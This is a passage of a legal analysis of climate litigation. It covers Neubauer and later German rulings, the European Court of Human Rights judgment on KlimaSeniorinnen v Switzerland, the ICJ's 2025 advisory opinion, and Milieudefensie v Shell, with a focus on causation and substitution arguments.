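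The court did consider whether Germany owed them a duty. It said one possible basis was that German emissions contribute, even if only to a small extent, to the harm they suffer. On that basis, Germany's small share of emissions would not excuse it from responsibility. But the court thought any such duty would differ from the one owed to residents, because Germany cannot build dykes or redesign cities in Bangladesh. It found that Germany would have fulfilled the duty in any event, through its international commitments and its measures to carry them out.

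A partial reply to the criticism is that early emissions cuts, which protect young Germans from having to cut abruptly later, also reduce warming in Bangladesh. But the order did not guarantee early cuts, because parliament could comply by planning the years after 2030 more carefully without lowering emissions before then.

### Parliament's response and later rulings

Parliament went further than the order required. In August 2021 it raised the target for 2030 from 55 to 65 per cent, set a target of 88 per cent for 2040 and brought neutrality forward from 2050 to 2045. The EU had also added to the pressure for change by agreeing in December 2020 to raise its own 2030 target from 40 to 55 per cent.

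The Constitutional Court soon limited the reach of its reasoning. Peel and Markey-Towler report that Remo Klinger, one of the lawyers in *Neubauer*, had also filed complaints against Bavaria, North Rhine-Westphalia and Brandenburg. In January 2022 the court declined to hear such complaints against the federal states, because no rule assigned each state even a rough total of emission cuts. The argument about future freedom therefore works only if the defendant has its own emissions budget, or something like one.

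In 2024 parliament weakened the system for correcting missed targets. The government now has to take further measures only if projections show two years in a row that emissions will exceed the permitted total. Rechtsanwälte Günther (2026), a law firm acting for complainants, argued in July 2026 that this delays correction until 2027 at the earliest. Experts had found an excess in 2024 but not in 2025, so the excess projected in 2026 counted only as the first of the two years required.

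Several groups have challenged the 2024 amendment before the Constitutional Court. Greenpeace's *Zukunftsklage* (2024) describes one complaint with more than 54,000 co-complainants. The complainants use the court's 2021 reasoning to argue that weaker controls let the state postpone emissions cuts. Greenpeace also argues that EU climate action does not relieve Germany of its own constitutional duty. The complaints were still pending in July 2026.

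Litigants have had more success with the Climate Act itself. In February 2025 the Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht) refused to hear a complaint against the government's 2023 climate programme. Its refusal, the *Nichtannahmebeschluss* (2025), directed the complainants to the administrative courts first. The environmental association Deutsche Umwelthilfe had already gone there, and on 29 January 2026 it won in the highest administrative court, the Bundesverwaltungsgericht. That court's *Klage auf Ergänzung des Klimaschutzprogramms 2023* (2026) established that the national climate targets are binding and that associations can sue to have an inadequate programme supplemented. The government had to add measures capable of reaching the 65 per cent target.

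This ruling gives associations a power they lacked in *Neubauer*, but the ruling is based on a statute. In 2021 the Constitutional Court said that missing the 2030 target would not in itself violate the constitution. If parliament lowered the target, the administrative courts would have less to enforce. The constitution would still impose some limits, because the 2021 order requires parliament to justify any weaker climate goal and adopt it openly.

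In *Netto Null als Dogma*, Müller-Franken, a professor of public law at Marburg, objects that courts are disregarding economic growth and social peace. That is a serious concern where judges choose a target themselves, but in the 2026 case parliament had chosen the target and the judges held the government to it. Civil courts have not extended these duties to companies in the same way, and the Federal Court of Justice has rejected a claim against two carmakers, as the law firm White & Case reports.

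New complaints challenge individual laws. On 1 October 2026 Kirchner (2026), in *Verfassungsklage gegen das schwarz-rote Heizungsgesetz*, reported that four young tenants and Deutsche Umwelthilfe were challenging a new buildings law that they say allows fossil-fuel heating for decades. According to Jendrischik (2026), in *Verfassungsbeschwerde gegen CCS-Gesetz*, Quaschning and the environmental association BUND, both complainants in the 2021 case, filed another complaint on 30 November against the buildings law, a law on carbon storage and support for gas-fired power stations.

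## The European Court of Human Rights and the International Court of Justice

On 9 April 2024, three years after *Neubauer*, the European Court of Human Rights ruled on climate change for the first time, in a case against Switzerland. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN court that settles disputes between states, followed with an advisory opinion on 23 July 2025. Both courts held that a state can breach its climate duties even if nobody can show that a particular harm would not have happened without its conduct. Finding a breach does not settle whether the state must pay for the harm.

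### The complaint against Switzerland

KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz is an association of more than 2,000 older women in Switzerland. Together with four individual women, it argued that the Swiss authorities were doing too little about climate change and that heatwaves are especially dangerous for older women. The Swiss courts dismissed the complaint without ruling on whether the climate policy was adequate, so the women took the case to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg.

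The Swiss government accepted that there was a climate emergency but questioned how much responsibility one country could bear for a problem that requires every country to act. Switzerland emits roughly 0.1 per cent of the world's greenhouse gases, or about 40 million tonnes a year. If all of this were carbon dioxide, stopping it for a year would avoid about 0.00002°C of warming, based on the IPCC's central estimate. That is about as much as the largest cut in dispute in *Urgenda* would have avoided.

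### How the court dealt with causation

In *Case of Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights divided causation into four questions (para. 425). It asked whether emissions change the climate, whether climate change endangers human rights, whether a state's conduct has harmed or endangered the people complaining, and how to assign responsibility to one state when many contribute. The court took the science and the danger to human rights as established because no government in the case had challenged the IPCC's findings.

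In paragraph 439 the court acknowledged that the link between one state's conduct and harm to particular people is "more tenuous and indirect" than in a case about local pollution, because a country's emissions are only part of the cause of the harm its residents suffer. But a state's climate duties are meant to reduce risk, and a state that neglects them makes the risk worse. The court therefore refused to apply a strict but-for test, either to the content of the state's duties or to who counts as a victim.

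The court then addressed the small-share argument, noting in paragraph 442 that the UN climate convention gives states common but differentiated responsibilities. It concluded that each state has its own share of responsibility and must act according to its own capabilities, whatever other states do or fail to do. A state therefore "should not evade its responsibility" by pointing to other states, including those outside the European human rights system.

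This is the principle of partial responsibility from *Urgenda*, and in paragraph 443 the court cited the same work by the International Law Commission in support. It also cited its own earlier cases, including *M.S.S. v Belgium and Greece* (2011). Belgium had sent an Afghan asylum seeker back to Greece, where the authorities detained him in degrading conditions and then left him destitute. The court held each country responsible for its own part in his treatment.

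That precedent shows that two states can both be responsible for one person's suffering. It is less helpful when a state's contribution is tiny, because Belgium's was large. The man would not have suffered the treatment in Greece if Belgium had let him stay. The court still had to explain why a state should act when its own action would barely change the result.

### The real-prospect test

It did so in paragraph 444, where it called the government's point the "drop in the ocean" argument. The court said that a claimant need not prove that action by the authorities would have prevented the harm. The claimant need only show that the state neglected reasonable steps that offered "a real prospect of altering the outcome or mitigating the harm".

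The court had developed this test in cases unrelated to the climate. In *O'Keeffe v Ireland* (2014), a teacher had sexually abused a pupil in the 1970s, when the state had no effective system for detecting and reporting abuse in schools. The court held Ireland responsible because such a system might well have protected her, even though nobody could know whether it would have.

Climate change differs from *O'Keeffe*, where the missing measure might not have worked but could have prevented the abuse altogether. A Swiss emissions cut is certain to have some effect, but only a minute one. The court applied a test designed for uncertainty to an effect that is merely small, and it did not say how small an effect could be and still count as "mitigating the harm".

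The Court came closest to an answer in the last sentence of paragraph 444, where it read the test together with Article 3(3) of the climate convention. Under that article, states should take measures to prevent or minimise the causes of climate change and mitigate its effects. Reducing emissions reduces a cause, even if nobody can measure the effect on a heatwave. The reasoning is therefore persuasive for climate change, but it relies on a treaty that Switzerland had joined.

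The test would work differently for a harm with a threshold, such as the death of the fish in the river with ten factories. Closing one factory has no real prospect of saving any fish if everyone knows that the other nine will continue. But it might save them all if nobody knows how many others will continue, or how much waste the fish can survive. That situation is closer to *O'Keeffe* than the Swiss case was, and a claimant would need evidence that the chance was real.

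The test does not defeat the substitution argument either. If someone else would emit every tonne that Switzerland saved, a Swiss measure would have no real prospect of mitigating anything. Paragraph 442 prevents a state from using other states' inaction as an excuse, but that is different from arguing that others would replace the emissions it cut. The European court had to consider the effects of other producers more directly in *Greenpeace Nordic v Norway* (2025), a case about oil exploration.

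### What Switzerland had failed to do

The court found, by 16 votes to one, a violation of Article 8, the right to private and family life. It interpreted that article as including a right to effective state protection from the serious adverse effects of climate change on life, health, well-being and quality of life. States have wide discretion over the means they choose, but less over whether to set adequate targets.

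In paragraph 550, the court listed what it would examine when judging a state's efforts. A state should set a date for reaching carbon neutrality and calculate how much it may emit before then, using a carbon budget or an equivalent method. It should also set interim targets, show whether it is meeting them, keep them up to date and act in good time.

Switzerland had not set a carbon budget or quantified its emission limits in an equivalent way. It had also missed its earlier reduction target, and its legislation for the following years had gaps. The government argued that no established method existed for calculating a national carbon budget. The court was not persuaded, noting that the IPCC had stressed the importance of carbon budgets. It was also convinced by the German Constitutional Court's answer to a similar argument in *Neubauer*.

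Unlike the Dutch courts, the European court did not order a percentage cut in emissions. It left Switzerland to choose its own measures, supervised by the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers. The court therefore did not need a fair-share benchmark as precise as the one in *Urgenda*. It also did not have to estimate how much harm Switzerland's failures had caused, because a state can lack an adequate plan whether its emissions are large or small.

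The judges unanimously found that Switzerland had also violated the right of access to a court under Article 6, because the Swiss courts had not seriously examined the association's complaint or the scientific evidence.

### Who may bring a case

The association won, but the court declared the four women's own complaints inadmissible. To bring a complaint, an individual must face especially intense effects of climate change and have a pressing need for protection because the state's measures are missing or inadequate. The women did not meet this high standard, even though the court accepted that older women are among those most vulnerable to heat.

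The court set the standard so high because climate change affects everyone, and the convention does not allow people to challenge a law merely on behalf of the public. An association can sue more easily. It must be lawfully established in the country concerned or have standing to act there, include defending human rights against climate change among its purposes, and be able to represent people at risk. It need not show that any member would individually qualify as a victim.

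The court found the applications in that day's two other climate cases inadmissible, according to the Council of Europe's *Three climate change rulings from the European Court of Human Rights*. Six young people in Portugal had brought one of them against 33 states, including Portugal. The court refused to extend the other 32 states' jurisdiction to people living in Portugal, and it held that the applicants should have used the Portuguese courts before complaining about Portugal.

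This limits the effect of partial responsibility. Each state must answer for its share of the harm, but generally only to people within its territory. A resident of Lisbon cannot use the convention to hold Germany responsible for German emissions, just as the complainants in Bangladesh could not benefit from the main argument in *Neubauer*.

### Judge Eicke's dissent

Tim Eicke, the British judge, was the only one to vote against the finding on Article 8. He agreed that the Swiss courts had denied the association access to justice. But he thought the majority had created a new right, and a new duty for states, without a sufficient basis in the convention or in earlier cases. In his view, the rule on associations also came too close to letting people sue on behalf of the public. He feared the judgment would raise false hopes of what courts can do and distract governments from cutting emissions.

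The majority answered much of this. It accepted in paragraphs 449 and 450 that elected authorities are better placed to choose policies, but held that a policy becomes a matter of law when it affects people's Convention rights. It also reasoned in paragraph 420 that short-term interests may prevail in politics while future generations, who will bear the heaviest burden, cannot take part. The German Constitutional Court had made much the same argument.

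A ruling on Article 6 alone would have been safer, since all 17 judges agreed on it. But it would have sent the association back to the Swiss courts without telling them what the convention required of a climate policy. Eicke's strongest point is that the text of Article 8 does not mention the new right, which the majority had to develop from pollution cases it called fundamentally different from climate cases. His objections concern whether the duty exists and who may enforce it, so they do not strengthen the drop-in-the-ocean defence for a state whose duty is accepted.

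### Compliance in 2026

Switzerland has resisted the judgment. Both chambers of its parliament adopted declarations in June 2024 saying the country was already doing enough. In September 2025 the Committee of Ministers invited Switzerland to consider an independent body to monitor its climate policy. The Grantham Research Institute's *Submission to the Committee of Ministers of the Council of Europe* (August 2026) recommended giving such a body secure funding and the power to assess progress, and requiring the government to give reasons for rejecting the body's advice.

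The government refused to create one. *Death by a Thousand Cuts* (Boillet and Blattner, 2026) reports that the government told the Committee so on 30 September 2026, and that the refusal was part of a pattern of resistance that began when the court delivered the judgment.

On 4 December 2026 the Committee announced that it would keep the case open. The next review is due by December 2027, according to Blick's *«Aînées pour le climat»* (2026). Ziegler's *Council of Europe wants Switzerland to act on ECHR climate ruling* (2026) reports that the Committee saw "certain risks" that Switzerland would not fully meet its 2030 targets and asked how it planned to meet them. Switzerland must also explain how it will monitor its policy without a climate council, according to Greenpeace Schweiz's *KlimaSeniorinnen-Urteil* (2026), a statement issued jointly with the association. The association has given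 the Committee a method for calculating a fair Swiss carbon budget.

This record gives some support to Eicke's doubts about what a court can achieve. More than two and a half years after the judgment, Switzerland has still not satisfied the Committee. But the government must keep accounting for its targets in public, which it would not have had to do if the association had won only on Article 6.

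### The duty to prevent harm in the 2025 advisory opinion

The European court applied one regional treaty. In March 2023, the UN General Assembly asked the ICJ what international law as a whole requires of states on climate change, and what the legal consequences are if they fail to comply. The ICJ's advisory opinions are not binding, but national and international courts often treat them as authoritative statements of the law.

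In *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change* (2025), the International Court of Justice relied on both the climate treaties and customary law, the unwritten rules that states accept as binding. Customary law obliges states to prevent significant harm to the environment. Some governments argued that this duty covers only direct cross-border harm, such as pollution flowing into a neighbour's river, and not harm from a global process to which everyone contributes. The court rejected this argument in paragraph 134 because it had already recognised in 1996 that the duty protects areas beyond any country's control.

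The duty is one of due diligence, meaning that a state must make a proper effort but does not have to succeed. States must use all means reasonably available to them to prevent harm as far as possible (paragraph 135). This involves taking appropriate measures in line with science and international standards, assessing risks, and notifying and consulting other states where appropriate (paragraph 136). More capable states must do more. The court called the standard "stringent" because the danger is well established and urgent (paragraph 138).

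The court accepted in paragraph 137 that all states contribute to the risk, though to very different degrees. It concluded that a risk of this kind calls for a general standard of conduct. It added in paragraph 276 that the duty can apply where many states and private actors cause harm together, even if one state's share is difficult to identify.

The court accepted part of the argument, often made by governments, that acting alone is pointless. It said in paragraph 141 that unco-ordinated efforts "may not lead to a meaningful result", and gave this as a reason for a duty to co-operate. The German Constitutional Court had drawn the same conclusion from Germany's dependence on other countries.

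The idea that a state must try even if its own efforts might fail comes from an earlier ICJ judgment. In 2007 the court held that Serbia had breached its duty to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica. The climate opinion repeatedly cites paragraph 430 of that judgment, which says that Serbia could not excuse itself even by proving that its own efforts would not have been enough, because several states acting together might have prevented the genocide.

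That reasoning applies even when a contribution makes no difference on its own, so it would also apply to the river, where no factory can save the fish alone. But each factory must have a duty to help prevent the harm, as every state had under the Genocide Convention.

### Breach of duty and payment for harm

The court treated a state's responsibility and proof that it caused harm as separate questions. The General Assembly had also asked about states that "have caused significant harm" to the climate, according to the United Nations transcript. This wording could suggest that a state is responsible only if someone first proves that it caused harm. The court explained in paragraph 427 that the wrongful act is the breach of a state's obligations, not the emission of greenhouse gases in itself. It added in paragraph 433 that causation is not a condition of responsibility as such but matters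 when a court decides on reparation.

What an injured state has to prove therefore depends on what it wants from the court.

| What the injured state wants | What it has to prove |
|---|---|
| A ruling that another state broke the law | The other state did less than its obligations required |
| An end to the breach | The breach is continuing |
| Compensation | A sufficiently direct and certain causal link between the breach and the damage |

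In paragraph 437, the court described two steps for deciding compensation. First, science can show whether climate change caused a particular event or trend. A court must then decide, on the evidence in that case, how far the damage is attributable to a particular state or group of states. The ICJ considered this link harder to prove than in cases of local pollution, but not impossible. Dunne, Gabbatiss and Lempriere (2025), in *ICJ*, reported that people harmed by climate change may, but will not necessarily, be entitled to reparations.

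A court can thus find that a state breached its duty without applying the but-for test, but still apply the test when deciding how much the state owes. In the Srebrenica judgment, the court held that Serbia could not defend itself by saying its efforts would have failed. It nevertheless refused to award compensation, because it could not be sure that the genocide would have been averted if Serbia had done its duty.

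A climate claimant might do better, because climate damage can be divided more easily. Suppose a state produced 1 per cent of the emissions behind a loss of $10 billion, and due diligence would have halved its emissions. If damage rises in proportion to emissions, the state's emissions account for $100 million of the loss, but its breach accounts for only $50 million. The claimant would have to show how much the state should have emitted as well as how much it did emit, so the parties would again dispute fair shares at this stage.

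The ICJ has also adapted its approach to causation. In a 2022 judgment on Uganda's part in the war in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, it said that when several actors cause an injury, a court may in some cases require one of them to repair all of it and in others divide the responsibility among them. It also awarded overall sums where exact proof was unavailable. In its climate opinion, it called the causal standard flexible enough for climate change, but it had no claim to decide and did not say how a judge should divide the damage.

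The European court also left the matter open. It had ordered Ireland to pay Louise O'Keeffe €30,000, so a finding under the real-prospect test can lead to compensation without but-for proof. But one pupil's suffering is easier to connect to a state's failure than heat damage is, and the court assesses compensation separately from the violation. KlimaSeniorinnen did not ask for damages, and the court awarded it €80,000 towards its legal costs.

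### What the rulings mean for companies

Both rulings concern the obligations of states. People can bring a case in the European court only against a state, and the General Assembly asked the ICJ only about states' obligations. Neither court ruled that a company has a duty to reduce its emissions.

Companies matter in both rulings because states have to regulate them. The European court recalled in paragraph 435 that a state can be responsible for failing to regulate private industry properly. UCLouvain's *ICJ, Advisory Opinion of 23 July 2025* notes that in paragraph 95 the ICJ included the conduct of non-state actors within a state's jurisdiction or effective control. In paragraph 428 the ICJ gave the example of a state failing to limit private actors' emissions. Conduct related to fossil fuel production, as well as consumption, may put a state in breach, and paragraph 427 mentions exploration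 licences and subsidies as examples.

A government that follows these rulings may therefore impose stricter rules on its oil companies or power stations. A claimant suing a company directly must still base the claim on a duty in national law. National judges can use the rulings to interpret that duty, although both courts relied on commitments that states had made to one another.

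## Milieudefensie v Shell: small share rejected, substitution accepted in part

The climate duties that courts recognised in *Urgenda*, *Neubauer* and *KlimaSeniorinnen* belong to states. The Dutch environmental group Milieudefensie argued that an oil company has one too. In 2021 a court in The Hague agreed and ordered Shell to cut its emissions by a net 45 per cent by 2030. In 2024 an appeal court confirmed that Shell has a duty but set the order aside, partly because other sellers could supply the fuel that Shell stopped selling. Milieudefensie has appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court, which heard the case in May 2026 and has yet to rule.

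### Shell's emissions and the claim

Milieudefensie, the Dutch branch of Friends of the Earth, and other campaign groups sued Shell in April 2019. They relied on the duty of care derived from Article 6:162 of the Dutch Civil Code, which makes it unlawful to breach unwritten rules of proper social conduct. Judges use legislation, fundamental rights, earlier judgments, expert reports and similar sources to decide what the duty requires in each case.

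Shell could not easily call itself a small emitter. The Hague Court of Appeal (2024) noted in its judgment that Shell reported 1,631 million tonnes of greenhouse gas emissions for 2019 across all three scopes. Milieudefensie's lawyers, Fruytier and Cox (2026), say in *Notes of the Oral Arguments* that only four countries emitted more than Shell, namely China, the United States, India and Russia.

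That comparison makes Shell's part look larger than it is. About 95 per cent of the total was Scope 3, and several parties can count the same Scope 3 tonne. When a Dutch driver burns petrol that Shell bought from another oil company, the carbon dioxide appears in that company's accounts, in Shell's accounts and in the Dutch national total. If Shell stops selling the petrol, the carbon dioxide disappears from Shell's accounts, but emissions fall only if nobody else sells the driver the same petrol.

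The fuel that Shell sold in 2023 accounted for 878 million tonnes of emissions. Shell had produced the fuel behind 319 million tonnes and had bought the fuel behind the other 559 million from other producers and resold it. The substitution argument later depended on this split.

### The 2021 order

The Hague District Court (2021) ordered Shell to cut the group's emissions by a net 45 per cent from 2019 levels by the end of 2030. It took the figure from IPCC scenarios for limiting warming to 1.5°C, in which global carbon dioxide emissions fall by about 45 per cent between 2010 and 2030. Milieudefensie had asked for an absolute cut, but the court ordered only a net one because the scenarios allow for removing carbon dioxide from the air.

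The court interpreted the duty of care in light of the rights to life and to private and family life, which Dutch courts had applied to the State in *Urgenda*. Those rights bind states, but Dutch judges can use the values behind them to decide what private parties owe one another. The court also used the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, under which companies should respect human rights wherever they operate. The principles are not legally binding, but Shell had endorsed them. In the court's view, a company could not simply wait and follow whatever states decided.

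How much Shell had to achieve depended on how much control it had over the emissions. It had to guarantee the result for the group's own emissions and make a serious effort to reduce those of its suppliers and customers. The court thought Shell could influence its customers' emissions by changing the mix of energy it sold and was free to stop investing in new oil and gas.

Shell argued that it could not solve climate change alone. The court accepted this, but held that Shell still had partial responsibility for the emissions it could control or influence. The Supreme Court had said much the same about the Netherlands in *Urgenda*.

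Shell also argued that competitors would take its place. The court answered that every reduction helps because it leaves more room in the carbon budget. As in *Urgenda*, this answers the small-share argument but not the substitution argument. More persuasively, the court also doubted that competitors would replace all of Shell's output, and it pointed to a causal link between limiting production and reducing emissions. But its order covered everything Shell sold, including fuel that other companies had produced, and on appeal Shell relied on this difference between production and sales.

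### The duty that survived the appeal

In its judgment of 12 November 2024, the Court of Appeal agreed with the District Court that protection from dangerous climate change is a human right and that this right helps define what companies owe others. It did not use the *Kelderluik* factors from the café cellar case, because it thought worldwide climate change was not quite like the dangers judges usually apply them to. It looked instead at how serious the threat is, how much a company has contributed to it and how much the company can do about it.

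On that basis the court held that companies like Shell must limit their carbon dioxide emissions, even where no statute requires it. This duty applied even though many others also emit. The court said that "everyone has a responsibility" to combat the danger, not only states.

The court attached two conditions, however: the company must contribute significantly to the problem and have the power to help solve it. These conditions set a lower limit, which the Supreme Court's phrase "no reduction is negligible" does not. A village garage that sells petrol would probably fall below it, but Shell clearly does not. The court expected more of Shell than of most companies because Shell had been a major seller of fossil fuels for over a hundred years and still was. In its account of the facts, the court noted that an internal Shell report had warned of the greenhouse effect in 1986.

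Shell objected that only legislators can weigh all the interests involved in moving away from fossil fuels, and that they had chosen not to set a percentage for each company. EU law makes large emitters buy allowances, report their emissions and draw up climate plans. The court agreed that judges must take these rules into account, but found no sign that the EU or Dutch legislators meant them to be a company's only obligations.

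The court also said that Shell's planned investments in new oil and gas fields might conflict with its duty of care. Shell expected about a quarter of its production in 2030 to come from fields that had not been producing in 2021. Companies need decades to recover the cost of platforms and pipelines, so they have a strong reason to keep selling oil and gas throughout that period, which researchers call carbon lock-in. The court did not decide whether the investments conflicted with Shell's duty, because Milieudefensie had asked only for a percentage cut in emissions.

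### Why the court fixed no percentage

The claim about Scopes 1 and 2 failed because Shell already seemed likely to do what Milieudefensie wanted. A Dutch court can order someone to avoid a future breach only if there is a threat of one. Shell planned to halve these emissions from their 2016 level by 2030, which both sides agreed went further than a 45 per cent cut from the 2019 level. By the end of 2023 it had cut them by 31 per cent. Milieudefensie replied that Shell had weakened its targets before, but the court did not think this made a breach likely.

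For Scope 3, the court looked for a scientific consensus on how much a company like Shell should cut. It accepted the consensus on 45 per cent, but that figure was a global average, and some countries and industries must cut more and others less. The average is a poor fit for Shell, which sells oil and gas but no coal. Suppose a power station switches from coal to Shell's gas, and its emissions fall from ten million tonnes a year to five million. World emissions fall by five million tonnes, but Shell's Scope 3 emissions rise by the same amount. A fixed cap on Shell's emissions could discourage that switch.

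The court then considered whether there was a separate figure for oil and gas. Even after Milieudefensie converted the studies to a common base year, its own figures for the cuts required by 2030 ranged from 28.5 to 51.7 per cent for oil and from 30.1 to 50.5 per cent for gas. Each side's experts disputed the other side's methods. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that advises on energy, had lowered its figure for oil from 35 per cent in 2021 to 28 per cent in 2023. The court declined to base a binding rule for one company on a changing forecast.

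Milieudefensie also invoked the precautionary principle, which allows action against a danger before the science is certain. The court replied that nobody doubted the danger of carbon dioxide and that the uncertainty was about the standard Shell had to meet. The principle, it said, did not entitle judges to resolve that uncertainty against a private party.

Fruytier and Cox criticised this reasoning before the Supreme Court. They argued that a duty and its content are inseparable, so the Court of Appeal should have used human rights, guidelines for companies and principles of climate law to choose among the scenarios, instead of demanding that scientists agree on one number. Citing an article by Dietz and colleagues in *Science*, they said that the spread of figures comes from different modelling assumptions and does not show that scientists disagree. They added that even the scenarios most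 favourable to the industry require a cut of about 30 per cent.

They supported that minimum with a calculation. Oil and gas cause 48 per cent of world carbon dioxide emissions, and everything else causes 52 per cent. A 60 per cent cut in everything else would remove 31.2 of the 45 percentage points the world needs. The other 13.8 points would have to come from oil and gas, whose own emissions would need to fall by 28.75 per cent. The result depends heavily on the 60 per cent assumption. If everything else fell by 70 per cent, oil and gas emissions would need to fall by only 18 per cent.

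The objection is still serious, because in *Urgenda* the Dutch courts also faced a range, of 25 to 40 per cent, and ordered the lowest figure in it. Milieudefensie gave the Court of Appeal a similar option by asking, as a last alternative, for 25 per cent, which was below all its converted figures. But some other estimates before the court were lower still. The IEA's 2021 report had gas falling by 18 per cent, and Shell said that the EU's climate laws would reduce oil by only 12 per cent. Governments, including the Dutch one, had also repeatedly supported the *Urgenda* range. Several guidelines do recommend that companies aim for 45 per cent or more, but the court read them as calls for a fair share or a maximum effort, which could mean different percentages for different companies.

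### How the court reasoned about substitution

The lack of a percentage was enough to defeat the Scope 3 claim. The court also considered Shell's argument that an order would be ineffective, since this might be a second reason to dismiss the claim.

Shell also argued that drivers and factories decide how much fuel they burn, and that it merely supplies what they want. The court rejected this. Shell had itself set targets for its Scope 3 emissions, which made little sense if it had no influence over them. An order would also not make Shell liable for its customers' conduct, because the duty concerned what Shell itself did.

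Shell did better with its argument about competitors. Under Article 3:303 of the Dutch Civil Code, a claimant must have a sufficient interest in the claim. The court compares the situation with and without the order, and the claim fails if the claimant would gain nothing from the order. The rule resembles redressability in US federal courts, though here the court applied it after recognising a duty. Milieudefensie was suing to protect people in the Netherlands and the Wadden Sea region from dangerous climate change. A cut in Shell's reported emissions would protect them only if less carbon dioxide reached the atmosphere as a result.

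The court therefore asked how Shell might comply. The District Court had left Shell free to choose its own method, and Milieudefensie had not challenged that part of the judgment. Shell could thus meet the target by reselling less fuel bought from others. Another trader would then buy that fuel from the producers and sell it to the same customers, and emissions would stay the same.

The court accepted the District Court's statement that every reduction in emissions helps, and noted that this was consistent with *Urgenda*. It denied only that an order against one company would necessarily reduce emissions.

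### The evidence about other traders

Shell relied on Richard Druce, an economist at the consultancy NERA, who had studied the 2001 collapse of Enron, a major American oil and gas trader. Enron's bankruptcy disrupted the market for immediate oil deliveries for only a few months, which suggested to Druce that other traders had quickly taken over its business. He expected other traders to do the same if Shell resold less fuel.

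Milieudefensie answered that Enron had been little more than a middleman. Shell's trading arm has its own tankers, refineries and storage terminals, and it lends money to independent producers. Milieudefensie compared earnings of about $1 a barrel at Enron with $86 at Shell. The court pointed out that the $86 also had to cover the cost of finding and producing Shell's own oil. It added that the order did not require Shell to close its trading arm. A competitor could take over the sales and, if it lacked tankers or storage, hire them from Shell.

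Milieudefensie's own experts, Erickson and Green, cited research finding that if the United States stopped issuing licences to extract fossil fuels, world consumption would fall by 0.2 to 0.6 units for every unit the country no longer produced. The court did not apply this result to Shell because the research concerned a whole country, not one company, and because it concerned production, which other businesses find harder to replace than sales.

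Only the second reason, that the research covered production rather than sales, is strong. Oil trades on a world market, and the proportion of withheld oil that others replace depends mainly on how buyers and other producers respond to a change in price. That proportion need not be very different for one company than for a whole country, although the total saving is much smaller. But research on production could not show what happens when one trader stops selling oil and another supplies its customers.

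Milieudefensie also argued that an order against Shell would make other companies more cautious about investing in fossil fuels. The court called this too speculative. The German court in *Neubauer* had accepted a similar argument without measurements. But Germany has a constitutional duty to seek cooperation, whereas Milieudefensie had to show that its own claim would achieve something.

### Reselling fuel and producing it

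A simplified example shows why the court's reasoning applies to reselling and less clearly to production. Suppose a company sells fuel that emits 90 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year when customers burn it. Fuel from its own wells accounts for 30 million tonnes and fuel it buys and resells for the other 60 million, the same proportions as at Shell. A court orders the company to cut the total by 30 million tonnes.

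| How the company complies | Change in its own reported emissions | Change in world emissions |
|---|---|---|
| It stops reselling half of the fuel it buys from others | 30 million tonnes less | None, if other traders take over the sales |
| It sells its wells to another producer | 30 million tonnes less | None, if the buyer produces as much as before |
| It shuts its wells and leaves the oil in the ground | 30 million tonnes less | 6 to 18 million tonnes less, if the range in the US research applies |

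When a trader withdraws, the supply of oil stays the same and the producer still wants to sell it, whereas shutting a well reduces the supply. The price then rises slightly, so some customers burn less and some other producers pump more. In the example, other producers replace between 12 and 24 million of the 30 million tonnes. That range comes from research on another question, so it illustrates how the effect works but does not establish its size for one company.

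Shell could have taken the first route. A 45 per cent cut from its 2019 level of 1,631 million tonnes leaves 897 million. Shell reported 1,204 million in 2023, so it still had to cut 307 million. Fuel it resold accounted for 559 million of the 2023 total, so it could have made the remaining cut by giving up a little over half of its resale business, without closing any wells. Giving up all of it would have brought Shell's total to about 60 per cent below the 2019 level, so only a much stricter order would have forced Shell to reduce its own production. This calculation is rough because the figures cover all greenhouse gases and the order covered only carbon dioxide.

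Shell's record also illustrates the second route. Between 2019 and 2023, emissions from fuel that Shell both produced and sold fell by 43 per cent, while emissions from fuel it resold fell by 21 per cent. The court attributed the difference to Shell's sale of production businesses. If the buyers kept the wells running, much of the 43 per cent fall did not reduce global emissions.

### Objections to the substitution ruling

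The outcome depended partly on how Milieudefensie had conducted the case. It had asked for a cut in Shell's combined emissions across all three scopes, and it had not challenged Shell's freedom to choose how to make the cut. During the appeal it asked the court to clarify that Shell could not comply by selling its assets. The court refused because Milieudefensie had not appealed and Shell's own appeal could not leave Shell worse off. A claimant who asked from the start for a limit on production, and for a ban on meeting that limit by selling wells, would face a weaker substitution argument.

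The ruling is also hard to reconcile fully with *Urgenda*. The courts in that case also left the defendant free to choose its measures, and none refused the order on the ground that the State might choose useless ones. The evidence best explains the difference. The Dutch State had not shown that emissions elsewhere would offset its cuts, whereas Shell could point to 559 million tonnes of resold fuel and an expert report on what would happen to it.

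The Court of Appeal judged the order by the least useful way Shell could obey it. Under the more generous real-prospect test from *KlimaSeniorinnen*, Milieudefensie might have argued that Shell would probably also reduce some of its own production. But the European test is used to decide whether a state has breached its duty, while the Dutch court was deciding whether a particular order would benefit the claimant. A company that wants to keep its most profitable business would also have good reason to give up reselling first.

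Another objection is that the Court of Appeal itself recognised that companies like Shell have a duty to limit their emissions, so a large competitor that takes over Shell's sales may be breaching its own duty. The court would then be refusing an order against one company because others might act unlawfully. This objection is good where the likely replacement is another major oil company. It is less convincing where the replacement is a small trader, which may not contribute enough to have the duty, or a company that Dutch courts cannot reach.

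### The case before the Supreme Court

Milieudefensie appealed to the Supreme Court, and Shell cross-appealed. The Supreme Court examines whether the Court of Appeal applied the law correctly and gave adequate reasons for its decision (Insurance Journal, 2026). It does not consider new facts.

At the hearing on 22 May 2026, Fruytier and Cox argued that Shell helps create the demand it claims only to meet. Shell plans to invest about $100 billion in producing oil and gas between 2023 and 2030, more than half of it in fields that are not yet producing. Once it has spent that money, it has a strong incentive to keep selling fuel and resist climate laws. The lawyers also said that anyone who shares responsibility must answer for that share even if others are not yet doing enough, because otherwise nobody could solve the problem.

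Neither argument fully answers the point about reselling. Lock-in is a good reason to think that limits on new fields would reduce emissions, but it has little to do with fuel that another company has already produced. The argument about shared responsibility defeats the excuse that others will not act, but it does not explain what emissions an order would prevent if others took over the same sales. The lawyers also said that an order would lower the Shell group's emissions. The Court of Appeal had not doubted that, but had asked what would happen to global emissions. Milieudefensie discussed effectiveness at greater length in a separate written submission.

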